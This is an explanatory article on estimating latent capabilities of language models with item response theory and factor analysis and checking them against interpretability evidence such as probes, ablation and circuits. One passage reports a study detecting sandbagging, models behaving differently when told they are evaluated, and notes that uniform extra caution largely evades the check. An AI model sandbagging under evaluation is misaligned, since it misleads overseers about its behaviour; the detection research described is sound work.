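# Checking capability estimates from behaviour against model internals

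## How capabilities are inferred from scores, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers and outside evaluators test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. There are now many benchmarks, and some researchers summarise the results with methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers people's hidden traits from their answers to tests. They use these methods to estimate latent capabilities, which are abilities, such as reasoning, that can't be observed directly and must be inferred from patterns of test results. Researchers in a separate field, interpretability, study the inside of language models by recording and altering the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. For some abilities both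 kinds of evidence now exist, so researchers can check one against the other.

In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) use the example of a statement that GPT-4 has a reasoning ability of 2.3 logits, the unit used for such estimates. The statement has at least three readings, which differ on what, if anything, inside GPT-4 corresponds to that number. In classical test theory, it means only that GPT-4's average result over many equivalent tests would be 2.3. In item response theory, it means that GPT-4 has an underlying capacity which, together with the difficulty of the questions, produces its right and wrong answers. In a network model, the number summarises many separate skills that support one another, with no single reasoning ability behind them.

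Of the three readings, only the item-response one leads us to expect a single capacity inside the model. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, whose account of validity Truong and Koyejo adopt, holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Test results alone often can't show which of the three readings is right, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

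BenchMIRT, a tool from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is already used to estimate which underlying capabilities each question in a benchmark draws on. One benchmark, WildJailbreak, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too often. BenchMIRT links the harmful prompts more closely to "safety" and the harmless ones to "general reasoning". The label "general reasoning" is based only on how models perform on the questions, not on observations of their internals.

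### From scores to factors

Capabilities are inferred from a table with one row for each language model and one column for each question, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. A model's accuracy is the average of its row. Two models with the same accuracy can fail on quite different questions.

Factor analysis starts from scores on several tests and tries to explain why they rise and fall together. It does so with factors, hidden variables on which each language model has its own value. The linear factor model writes the score on test j as

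Xⱼ = λⱼ₁F₁ + λⱼ₂F₂ + … + λⱼₖFₖ + εⱼ

Xⱼ is the score, and F₁ to Fₖ are the factors. Each λ is a loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. The last term, εⱼ, is error, the part of the score specific to test j. If two tests (rescaled to have the same spread) depend on one factor with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors are unrelated, their scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that best reproduce them. A general factor is a single factor that nearly all the tests in a set depend on.

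Factors describe differences among models, so if every model in a sample were equally good at arithmetic, arithmetic would produce no factor, even if a large part of each network handled it. A solution with several factors is also not unique, because the analyst can rotate the axes to get new factors that reproduce the correlations equally well. Which factor gets called "reasoning" is therefore partly the analyst's choice.

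### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) works with single questions, which psychometricians call items. Its two-parameter logistic form, the 2PL, gives the probability that model m gets item j right:

P(xₘⱼ = 1) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xₘⱼ is the scored answer, θₘ is the model's ability, and bⱼ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The discrimination aⱼ sets how steeply the probability of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is one half.

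If every item has a discrimination of 1, the model with an ability of 2.3 has a σ(2.3) = 0.91 chance of success on an item of difficulty 0. Its chance falls to σ(0.3) = 0.57 at difficulty 2 and σ(−1.7) = 0.15 at difficulty 4. If the hardest item had a discrimination of 2 instead, the model's chance on that item would be σ(−3.4) = 0.03.

In practice, ability is unknown and has to be estimated from the answers. Suppose a model gets the items of difficulty 0 and 2 right and the item of difficulty 4 wrong. The probability of this pattern is 0.06 for an ability of 0, 0.44 for an ability of 2.3, and 0.25 for an ability of 5. It is highest, at 0.51, for an ability of about 3.1. Because 0.51 is only slightly higher than 0.44, three answers leave the estimate very uncertain. Analysts often add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any answers, about how abilities are distributed. A common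 choice is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which lowers the most probable ability in this example from 3.1 to about 1.0. With several hundred informative items, the answers outweigh the prior.

IRT and factor analysis are closely related. Multiplying out the 2PL shows that discrimination acts as a loading and ability as the factor. Versions of IRT with several abilities per model are in effect factor models for right-or-wrong answers. Standard IRT also assumes local independence, which means that once ability is fixed, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Several questions about the same reading passage can break that assumption. Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, compares the ability scale to degrees Celsius. Differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention, so an ability of 1.8 is not twice an ability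 of 0.9.

A hierarchical Bayesian model also accounts for how the data are nested, with items inside benchmarks and benchmarks inside domains. The estimate for each group draws on data from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The model gives a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single number. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Researchers can also include the demands of each task in such a model, as in measurement layouts, which are networks that link task demands and a system's capabilities to its performance.

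### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) shows how researchers make and use such estimates. The team consisted of two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They tested up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. An answer scored 1 if it was the one the benchmark rewards, which generally meant refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one, or telling the truth. After the team dropped unanswered items and items on which all models scored the same, 5,067 remained.

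| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Items | Factor in the final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model | 1,318 | refusal strictness (reversed) |
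| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | text-similarity model | 817 | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | string match | 520 | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm | string match | 200 | contextual harm |

The team fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates. The data had far more items than models, whereas human tests tend to have thousands of test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. This problem affected the discrimination estimates. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination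 in the other. Priors on the item parameters raised this to 68%.

The team then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities, using the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard ability. A model that refuses more of everything therefore scores higher on the first two and lower on the third, and these differences would partly cancel in an average of all eight.

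The evidence for three factors is mixed, so the team treats "at least two" as the safe conclusion. One standard index of fit reaches its usual threshold only with three factors, while a second method for counting factors gives two or three, depending on the variant. When a multidimensional model is fitted directly to individual items, one criterion favours two factors, though a third brings modest gains.

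The names of the factors are less certain than their number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call them "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs", and have not established construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, loads on the factor called truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are also the only two benchmarks in the set that rely on string matching, where a program searches the answer for fixed phrases, so some of what they share could be the scoring method. It is also doubtful whether strictness is an ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities from propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in particular ways. Traditional IRT assumes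 that success rises steadily with the trait, but a model can be too strict.

The estimates are still useful, for instance for shortening tests. An item carries the most information when a model is about as likely to pass as to fail it. Under the 2PL, the amount is a²P(1 − P). For the model with ability 2.3 in the earlier example, the item of difficulty 2 carries 0.24 units and the item of difficulty 0 only 0.08. An adaptive test uses the answers so far to choose the next item on this basis. About ten items chosen this way estimated HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmark. The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues pursue the same saving in concurrent work, *Efficient Safety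 Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

A fitted IRT model also gives a probability for a whole pattern of answers, and the team used this to look for sandbagging, a deliberate change of behaviour under test. They tested the check on models whose prompt said they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of runs in which the extra caution covered only one category of harm and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set it off. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious everywhere, because such a model resembles an ordinary strict one. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of those runs. The team did not test models trained to evade detection, which would probably be harder to catch.

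None of these uses depends on whether "refusal strictness" exists inside any model. Short tests and audits work as long as the formula predicts answers well, which it could do under any of the three readings of an ability estimate. Interpretability researchers can look for refusal strictness directly, but only in models whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) they can access. This excludes the models in the sample that outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

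### Activations, attention heads and neurons

Subject–verb agreement is a convenient example because the right answer is obvious. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". The model predicts the verb at "cabinet", which is singular in both. It therefore has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information forward to "cabinet", and use it to favour one verb form.

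A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Each token position has a running list of these numbers called the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as a shared communication channel. Every component takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Verb conjugation depends on this kind of transfer, and *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes heads that strongly link the verb position to the subject. The other main component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own contribution. Pythia-1b, a small open model that Yao and colleagues study, has 16 layers,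 each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads usually respond to several unrelated things. It also distinguishes two approaches: taking the network apart and trying to find out what each part does, or starting from a concept, such as grammatical number, and looking for the parts that correspond to it.

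### Probes, and the difference between present and used

A probe belongs to the second way of working. It is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property off a model's activations. To build one for subject number, the researcher runs a few hundred sentences through the model, records the activations at "cabinet" in some layer as a vector h, and labels each sentence singular or plural. The probe might then be

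p(plural) = σ(w·h + c)

where training sets the weights w and the constant c. If it does well on new sentences, information about the subject's number is present at that layer and position. Training one probe per layer shows where the information becomes easiest to read.

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says, "Decodability is not causality". For example, the activations at "cabinet" may contain the subject's number even though no later layer uses it. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may instead pick up the identity of particular words, which is one reason researchers run control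 probes. Conversely, according to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), activations can affect a model's output even where a probe reads little from them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, one way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers remove that information from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If the model still chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" as reliably as before, it was not depending on that information in those activations.

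### Ablation and patching

Evidence of use comes from interventions such as ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a model to see what performance the model loses. For subject-verb agreement, Yao and colleagues measure performance by the gap G, the natural logarithm of the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are". If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.01, then G = log 20, or about 3.0. A model with no preference between the two has a gap of 0.

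Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but the component may never normally output zero, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average activation over many sentences, which keeps it in a more normal range and removes the information it carried about this sentence. Replacement uses the component's activation from the other sentence of the pair, so the component behaves as if the subject had been "keys".

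Yao and colleagues derive two measures from these operations. With mean ablation they calculate necessity:

necessity = (G(normal) − G(ablated)) / G(normal)

If ablating a head takes the gap from 3.0 to 0.6, its necessity is 0.8. With replacement they calculate sufficiency:

sufficiency = (G(singular) − G(replaced)) / (G(singular) − G(plural))

G(singular) and G(plural) are the normal gaps on the two sentences, say 3.0 and −3.0. If replacing one head's activation moves the gap on the singular sentence from 3.0 to −1.8, the head's sufficiency is 4.8 / 6.0, again 0.8. Because removing enough of a network will harm almost anything it does, Li and Subramani compare each ablation with ablating the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type.

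Replacement from a paired sentence is a form of activation patching. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, use it in the direction of repair. Applied to the present example, their procedure takes "The key to the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The keys to the cabinet" as the corrupted one. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the output of every attention head, then runs the corrupted prompt and swaps in the stored output of one head. The measure is

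recovery = (G(patched) − G(corrupted)) / (G(clean) − G(corrupted))

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head that makes no difference scores 0, and one that restores the clean preference completely scores 1. Repeating this for every head produces a map of where the relevant information passes. Li and Subramani describe the opposite direction, in which corrupted activations go into a clean run and the measure is the harm they do.

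Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. For the 131,072 neurons of Pythia-1b that soon becomes expensive, and researchers turn to attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the gap changes when one activation changes by a tiny amount. The estimate for each component is

effect ≈ (change in activation) × (gradient of the gap)

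A single backward pass through the network yields all the gradients. The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, so it can be wrong where the response is nonlinear. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input. Another refinement, relevance patching, changes how the signal travels backwards to reduce noise. Yao and colleagues use relevance patching to find candidate neurons, then test them with real interventions.

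### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for most of its behaviour on one task. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs or single neurons and whose edges are the flow of information between them. They score the nodes by patching or attribution and keep the highest-scoring ones. For subject-verb agreement after "the key to the cabinet", a circuit would contain some neurons at "key" that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural, one or more heads that carry that information to "cabinet", and some neurons there that favour "is" or "are".

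Researchers usually test a circuit for faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. If the full model has a gap of 3.0 and the circuit alone has a gap of 2.4, the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour, provided that the gap is 0 with everything ablated. They test completeness by ablating the circuit instead, which should reduce performance as much as ablating all the components under consideration. To compare two tasks, researchers can run the circuit found for one task on the other. The share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers on the other task is its cross-task faithfulness.

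Circuit overlap is the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number of parts in either circuit. It is also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union (IoU). Two circuits of 20 heads with 10 in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33, although half of each circuit is shared. Some overlap arises by chance, and this amount grows with the size of the circuits. Two random sets of 20 heads out of Pythia-1b's 128 would have about 3 in common, an overlap of roughly 0.08. Overlap also depends on how the researcher found the circuits, since different discovery methods can pick out different parts for the same task.

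## What it would take for internal evidence to confirm or refute a capability estimate

Suppose a model's scores on ten benchmarks give it a high estimate of reasoning ability, and researchers then ablate parts of it. They might find one set of neurons whose removal lowers all ten scores without affecting scores on unrelated tests, or they might find that each benchmark depends on different neurons. Whether the first finding would confirm the estimate and the second would refute it depends on what it means for a test to measure a capability. Psychologists have three main accounts of that.

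### Three accounts of construct validity

In psychologists' terms, a latent capability is a construct, as are anxiety and intelligence in people.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set out the causal account, on which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the differences in scores. Correlation is not enough, since children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects scores, rather than its relations to other attributes. In a language model, researchers can record and change the computations that make up those processes, so internal evidence could in principle settle whether a test is valid.

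On this account, shared neurons would be good evidence for a reasoning ability, while separate neurons would count against one without refuting it. The same three psychologists had argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the causal relation holds between test takers, not inside any one of them. Differences in reasoning ability between models could cause the differences in their scores even if no single component of any model does the reasoning. To settle this, researchers would have to find an internal difference between models and show that it causes the difference in scores.

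Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct by the system of laws in which it occurs, which they call a nomological network. Some of these laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect constructs with things people can observe. One example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on learning that they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test measures academic ambition instead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same two requirements to AI benchmarks. Tests of one capability should agree (convergent validity), and the scores should also separate different capabilities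 (discriminant validity).

On the nomological account, an internal finding is one more relation that the network has to fit. Cronbach and Meehl mention a forerunner of ablation. The psychologist Porteus found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests, and he argued that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. His argument works only for someone who already expects such surgery to damage planning. Similarly, finding that ten reasoning benchmarks use separate neurons conflicts with the network only if the network includes a law that reasoning tasks depend on shared parts. Someone who defines reasoning purely by correlations among scores has no such law and can leave the estimate as it is. Cronbach and Meehl accept that, as a result, people who attach different networks to the same word can't validate a test for one another.

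Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed an argument-based account, in which validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score and not to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning and write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. Researchers state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

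A company might use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms. It has to assume that the models haven't memorised the benchmark's answers and that the scores predict performance on tax forms. Internal evidence might help to check for memorisation. It would then resemble what psychologists call evidence based on response processes, meaning evidence about how test takers arrive at their answers. Padilla's *Validity evidence based on response processes* discusses this kind of evidence for human tests. To check the prediction, the company only needs a trial with tax forms. If the scores predict performance well in the trial, it makes little difference to the company whether the ten benchmarks share neurons.

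Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, as does Hood (2009) in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*. The causal account concerns what makes a test valid, and the argument-based account concerns how researchers can justify the inferences they draw from its results. Separate neurons would therefore be a bigger problem for the claim that a model has a single reasoning ability than for the claim that it will do well on an eleventh reasoning benchmark.

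### Whether the causal account asks too much of language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal account requires evidence nobody has. Reasoning in people plausibly corresponds to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but he thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He puts the burden of proof on realists, who hold that capabilities exist inside models and cause their scores.

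Realists could cite interpretability research as proof, but Freiesleben replies that this research has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as those connected with Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He would be convinced only by robust links between internal structures and the behaviour that people associate with complex capabilities.

His answer concerns how much evidence exists so far, which can change. Some researchers already apply ablation to broad abilities. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), for example, zeroes the parameters most important for an ability and measures the effect on benchmarks. The causal account also doesn't require a complex capability to have its own circuit. A capability spread across the whole network would meet both conditions if differences in it caused differences in scores. It would be harder to find, though, and a realist who defends a capability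 that nobody can locate should explain how anyone could discover that it was absent.

A stricter realist could accept that the evidence is missing and conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. But the realist can agree that such talk is useful. A cost-of-living index is useful even though no single quantity causes all the prices that go into it. Benchmark averages could be useful in the same way without measuring an ability.

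The weakest form of realism identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. Freiesleben objects that one behaviour generally doesn't cause another. For example, a model's success on tasks about other people's beliefs doesn't cause its success on reasoning tasks. Without the causal claim, this realism is left with only a network of statistical relations, much like Cronbach and Meehl's. The objection seems right, so a realist of this kind can't expect internal evidence to be decisive.

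Freiesleben's own proposal makes contrary evidence hard to interpret. He suggests starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning and working memory are correlated. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are poor or the human theory doesn't fit language models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. If researchers always did that, no result would count against the theory.

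As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl recommend checking every revised test or theory against fresh data. They also recommend watching how people work through a test. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score does not show that someone is poor at mathematics. Researchers could similarly look inside a language model to find out whether it fails a memory benchmark because it loses the information or because it misinterprets the instructions. Internal evidence can therefore be useful even to someone who rejects the causal account.

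Freiesleben also argues that if capabilities have causes inside models, they will produce systematic correlations. This holds only for abilities on which models differ, since an ability that all models have to the same degree produces no factor. An ablation might still reveal such an ability.

### Four questions for each comparison

The three accounts give internal evidence different weight, but they lead to the same questions about any study that compares such evidence with a capability estimate.

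- Did researchers use the same models and tasks on both sides? A circuit from one small open model, found with simplified prompts, bears on a factor only if the result carries over to the models and tests behind that factor.
- Did they intervene? The causal account requires a causal link between the capability and the scores, which a probe alone can't establish. Cronbach and Meehl likewise consider a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than one after uncontrolled events.
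- What result would have counted against the capability? Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment wasn't a proper test of it. If researchers find no shared neurons, that means little unless their method can find shared neurons where they are known to exist.
- Does a rival explanation predict the same data? As Borsboom and colleagues point out, any set of data is compatible with indefinitely many theories. Common rivals for language models are size (larger models may have both higher scores and clearer internal structure), similar wording across questions, and distortions caused by the method of analysis.

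### Psychological traits in 14 language models

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) compares an internal measure with a behavioural one across 14 models. Both measure psychological traits, such as loneliness and empathy, of people the models simulate. Because these traits aren't capabilities of the models, the study can't confirm or refute a capability estimate, but it does show how much work such a comparison takes.

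The study extends earlier work that examined only behaviour. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 816 people's answers to a personality questionnaire and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people would. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers closely resembled those in people's answers. Hsu and colleagues used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which have 114 questions and cover 16 traits. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the others as that student. They repeated this with each questionnaire in the prompt. They tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in seven sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each with a base version trained to continue text and an instruct version trained further to follow instructions.

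For the behavioural measure, the team took every pair of traits and plotted the correlation in the model's answers against the correlation among the students. The slope of the fitted line shows how strongly the model reproduces the human pattern. If one pair of traits correlates 0.2 higher than another among students, the gap will average 0.3 in the answers of a model with a slope of 1.5. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the human pattern, so a higher slope doesn't necessarily mean a better simulation.

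The internal measure uses a direction in the model's activations for each trait. To find the direction for loneliness, the team prompted the model with invented people who gave the loneliest possible answers, then with others who gave the least lonely ones, and filled in all other answers at random. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The team then measured how similar the directions were for each pair of traits and correlated these similarities with the correlations between the same traits in people. The result, called the geometry score here, is high if traits that go together in people also have similar directions in the model.

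| Model | Behavioural slope | Geometry score | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.03 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 1.41 | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 1.53 | 0.66 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 1.28 | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 1.35 | 0.37 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B Base | 1.00 | −0.06 | 1.63 |

Across all 14 models, the geometry score and the behavioural slope correlate at r = 0.68 (p = 0.008). Model size doesn't account for this, since the correlation was 0.69 after the team removed from both measures whatever the logarithm of model size could predict. When the team also controlled for whether a model was a base or an instruct version, the correlation fell to 0.55, which with only 14 models is just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models. Models from the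 same family also resemble each other, so the 14 are not really independent cases.

Similar wording explains little of the average geometry score, which fell only from 0.115 to 0.113 after controlling for how similarly the questions were worded. The exaggeration is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute it to noise filtering, because random error in people's answers weakens the human correlations and the models' answers lack that error. When Hsu and colleagues corrected the correlations between the seven questionnaires for such error, slopes in the models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed above 1, at 1.19–1.39. The same correction applied to all 16 traits gave slopes of only 0.62–0.92, which the team attributes to unreliable error estimates for traits that the students answered only two questions about.

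The probe slopes in the table come from a second internal measure, which the team applied to nine of the models. They trained regressions to predict the answer to a question from the model's activations just before it answered, and calculated a slope from the predictions as before. These slopes ranged from 1.38 to 1.77, while the same models' behavioural slopes ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. At face value, even small models internally represent an exaggerated version of the human pattern that doesn't appear in their answers.

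As a synthetic control, Hsu and colleagues generated scores for 272 imaginary students with the same correlations as the real scores, turned them into long lists of numbers resembling activations, added noise, and ran the regressions on them. The correct slope was 1 by construction, but the method returned 1.03–1.11 with the least noise and 1.39–1.56 with the most. It recovered the pattern of correlations almost perfectly but made them too strong, so some of the high probe slopes are an effect of the method.

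The team then estimated this inflation for each model and subtracted it. The remainders ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 and still correlated with the behavioural slopes at 0.88, compared with 0.91 before the subtraction. But the correction is only approximate, because its noise estimates came from the trait directions, not the regressions. It was also smallest for Qwen 14B Instruct, the model with the highest behavioural slope, which helps preserve the correlation.

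Qwen 14B Base fits least well with the idea that the geometry explains the behaviour. It exaggerates the human pattern, with a slope of 1.28, but its geometry score is only 0.13. Its probe slope is nearly as high as the instruct version's. Either models can produce the behaviour without this geometry, or the method misses the geometry in base models. The prompts could matter, because the team found the directions while models answered open-ended questions but tested behaviour with questionnaire items.

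An intervention could help to decide whether trait directions produce the model's answers, but the team's interventions were exploratory. They added the directions to the activations and recorded how the answers changed. In one run on Llama 8B Instruct, using directions from regressions, the pattern of changes correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In another, using directions like those behind the geometry score, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant. Neither run tested whether the model relies on these directions when it answers as a particular student. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Hsu and colleagues suggested that language models "encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs". They are more cautious in the full text of November 2026, which reports that researchers can read the information from the activations and that the geometry matches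 the human pattern in some models, but states that neither result shows the directions produce the answers.

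## Agents built with known abilities: testing a hierarchical Bayesian model

Hsu and colleagues ran their regressions on artificial data whose true slope was 1 and found that the regressions inflated the slopes. Researchers can check a method for estimating capabilities in the same way, by inventing agents with chosen abilities and seeing whether the method recovers those abilities from the test results. The researchers who introduced measurement layouts in 2023 did this with 30 invented agents.

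The tests take place in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent moves around to collect rewards and avoid hazards. An agent here is a program that chooses movements based on what it sees, often a neural network trained by trial and error. Many of the tasks are adapted from experiments on animals and young children. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a standard set of 900 tasks.

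### From task features to a probability of success

The simplest layout covers tasks in which the agent only has to reach a reward. The analyst first describes each task by the reward's distance and size, whether it starts in front of the agent, beside it or behind it, and whether it is to the left or right. A reward that is farther away, smaller or behind the agent makes the task harder, so these features are treated as demands. Left or right shouldn't matter, so the analyst uses that feature to detect a bias towards one side.

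Linking functions then turn capabilities and demands into probabilities:

navigation performance = σ(N − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

visual performance = σ(V − smallness)

N and V are the agent's navigation and visual abilities, and σ is the same function as in IRT. "Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, ½ for one beside it and 1 for one behind it, so a reward directly behind counts as one and a half times as far away. "Side" is −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right. Each ability is measured in the same unit as its demand. For example, if distance is in metres, an unbiased agent with a navigation ability of 20 successfully navigates to a reward 20 metres ahead half the time.

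Nobody observes these two performances. They are intermediate nodes, which the layout combines into the probability of something people do observe, namely whether the agent gets the reward:

success = (1 − noise) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise × constant

Because the layout multiplies the two performances, good eyesight can't make up for poor navigation. The noise term allows for results unrelated to the demands.

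The analyst also needs priors. In this layout, every value of N and V within the range of the matching demand is equally likely beforehand, as is every noise level from 0 to 1, and the bias follows a bell curve centred on 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a profile given the results is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those results under that profile. Calculating this for every profile is impractical, so PyMC, a software library for Bayesian models, draws a sample of profiles in which more probable ones appear more often. The researchers ran two chains of draws, discarded 1,000 tuning draws and kept the next 1,000. The average of the kept draws is the estimate, and their spread shows its uncertainty.

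An analyst can do all this for a single agent, whereas factor analysis needs many systems to compare, and IRT needs them to estimate each item's difficulty. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the high score* that the demands in a layout are already known. A layout can therefore detect even an ability that all agents have to the same degree. But the analyst has to choose the right features and formulas before seeing any estimate.

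### Two abilities and the tasks that separate them

A smaller layout, without bias or noise, shows how one agent's results can separate two abilities:

success = σ(navigation − navigation demand) × σ(memory − memory demand)

An agent might have a navigation ability of 1 and a memory ability of −1. On a task with a navigation demand of 0 and a memory demand of −3, perhaps because the reward is out of sight for only a moment, its chance of success is σ(1) × σ(2) = 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.64. A second task has the same route but hides the reward for longer, which raises the memory demand to 1. The chance of success falls to σ(1) × σ(−2) = 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.09.

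Navigation can't explain the fall in success rate, because its demand is the same in both tasks. Its effect cancels out when we divide one success rate by the other, so the ratio, about 0.135, depends only on memory. Only a memory ability of −1 produces this ratio. Once we know the memory ability, we can calculate the navigation ability from either success rate. The table compares this agent with one whose two abilities are swapped.

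| Navigation demand | Memory demand | Success with navigation 1, memory −1 | Success with navigation −1, memory 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

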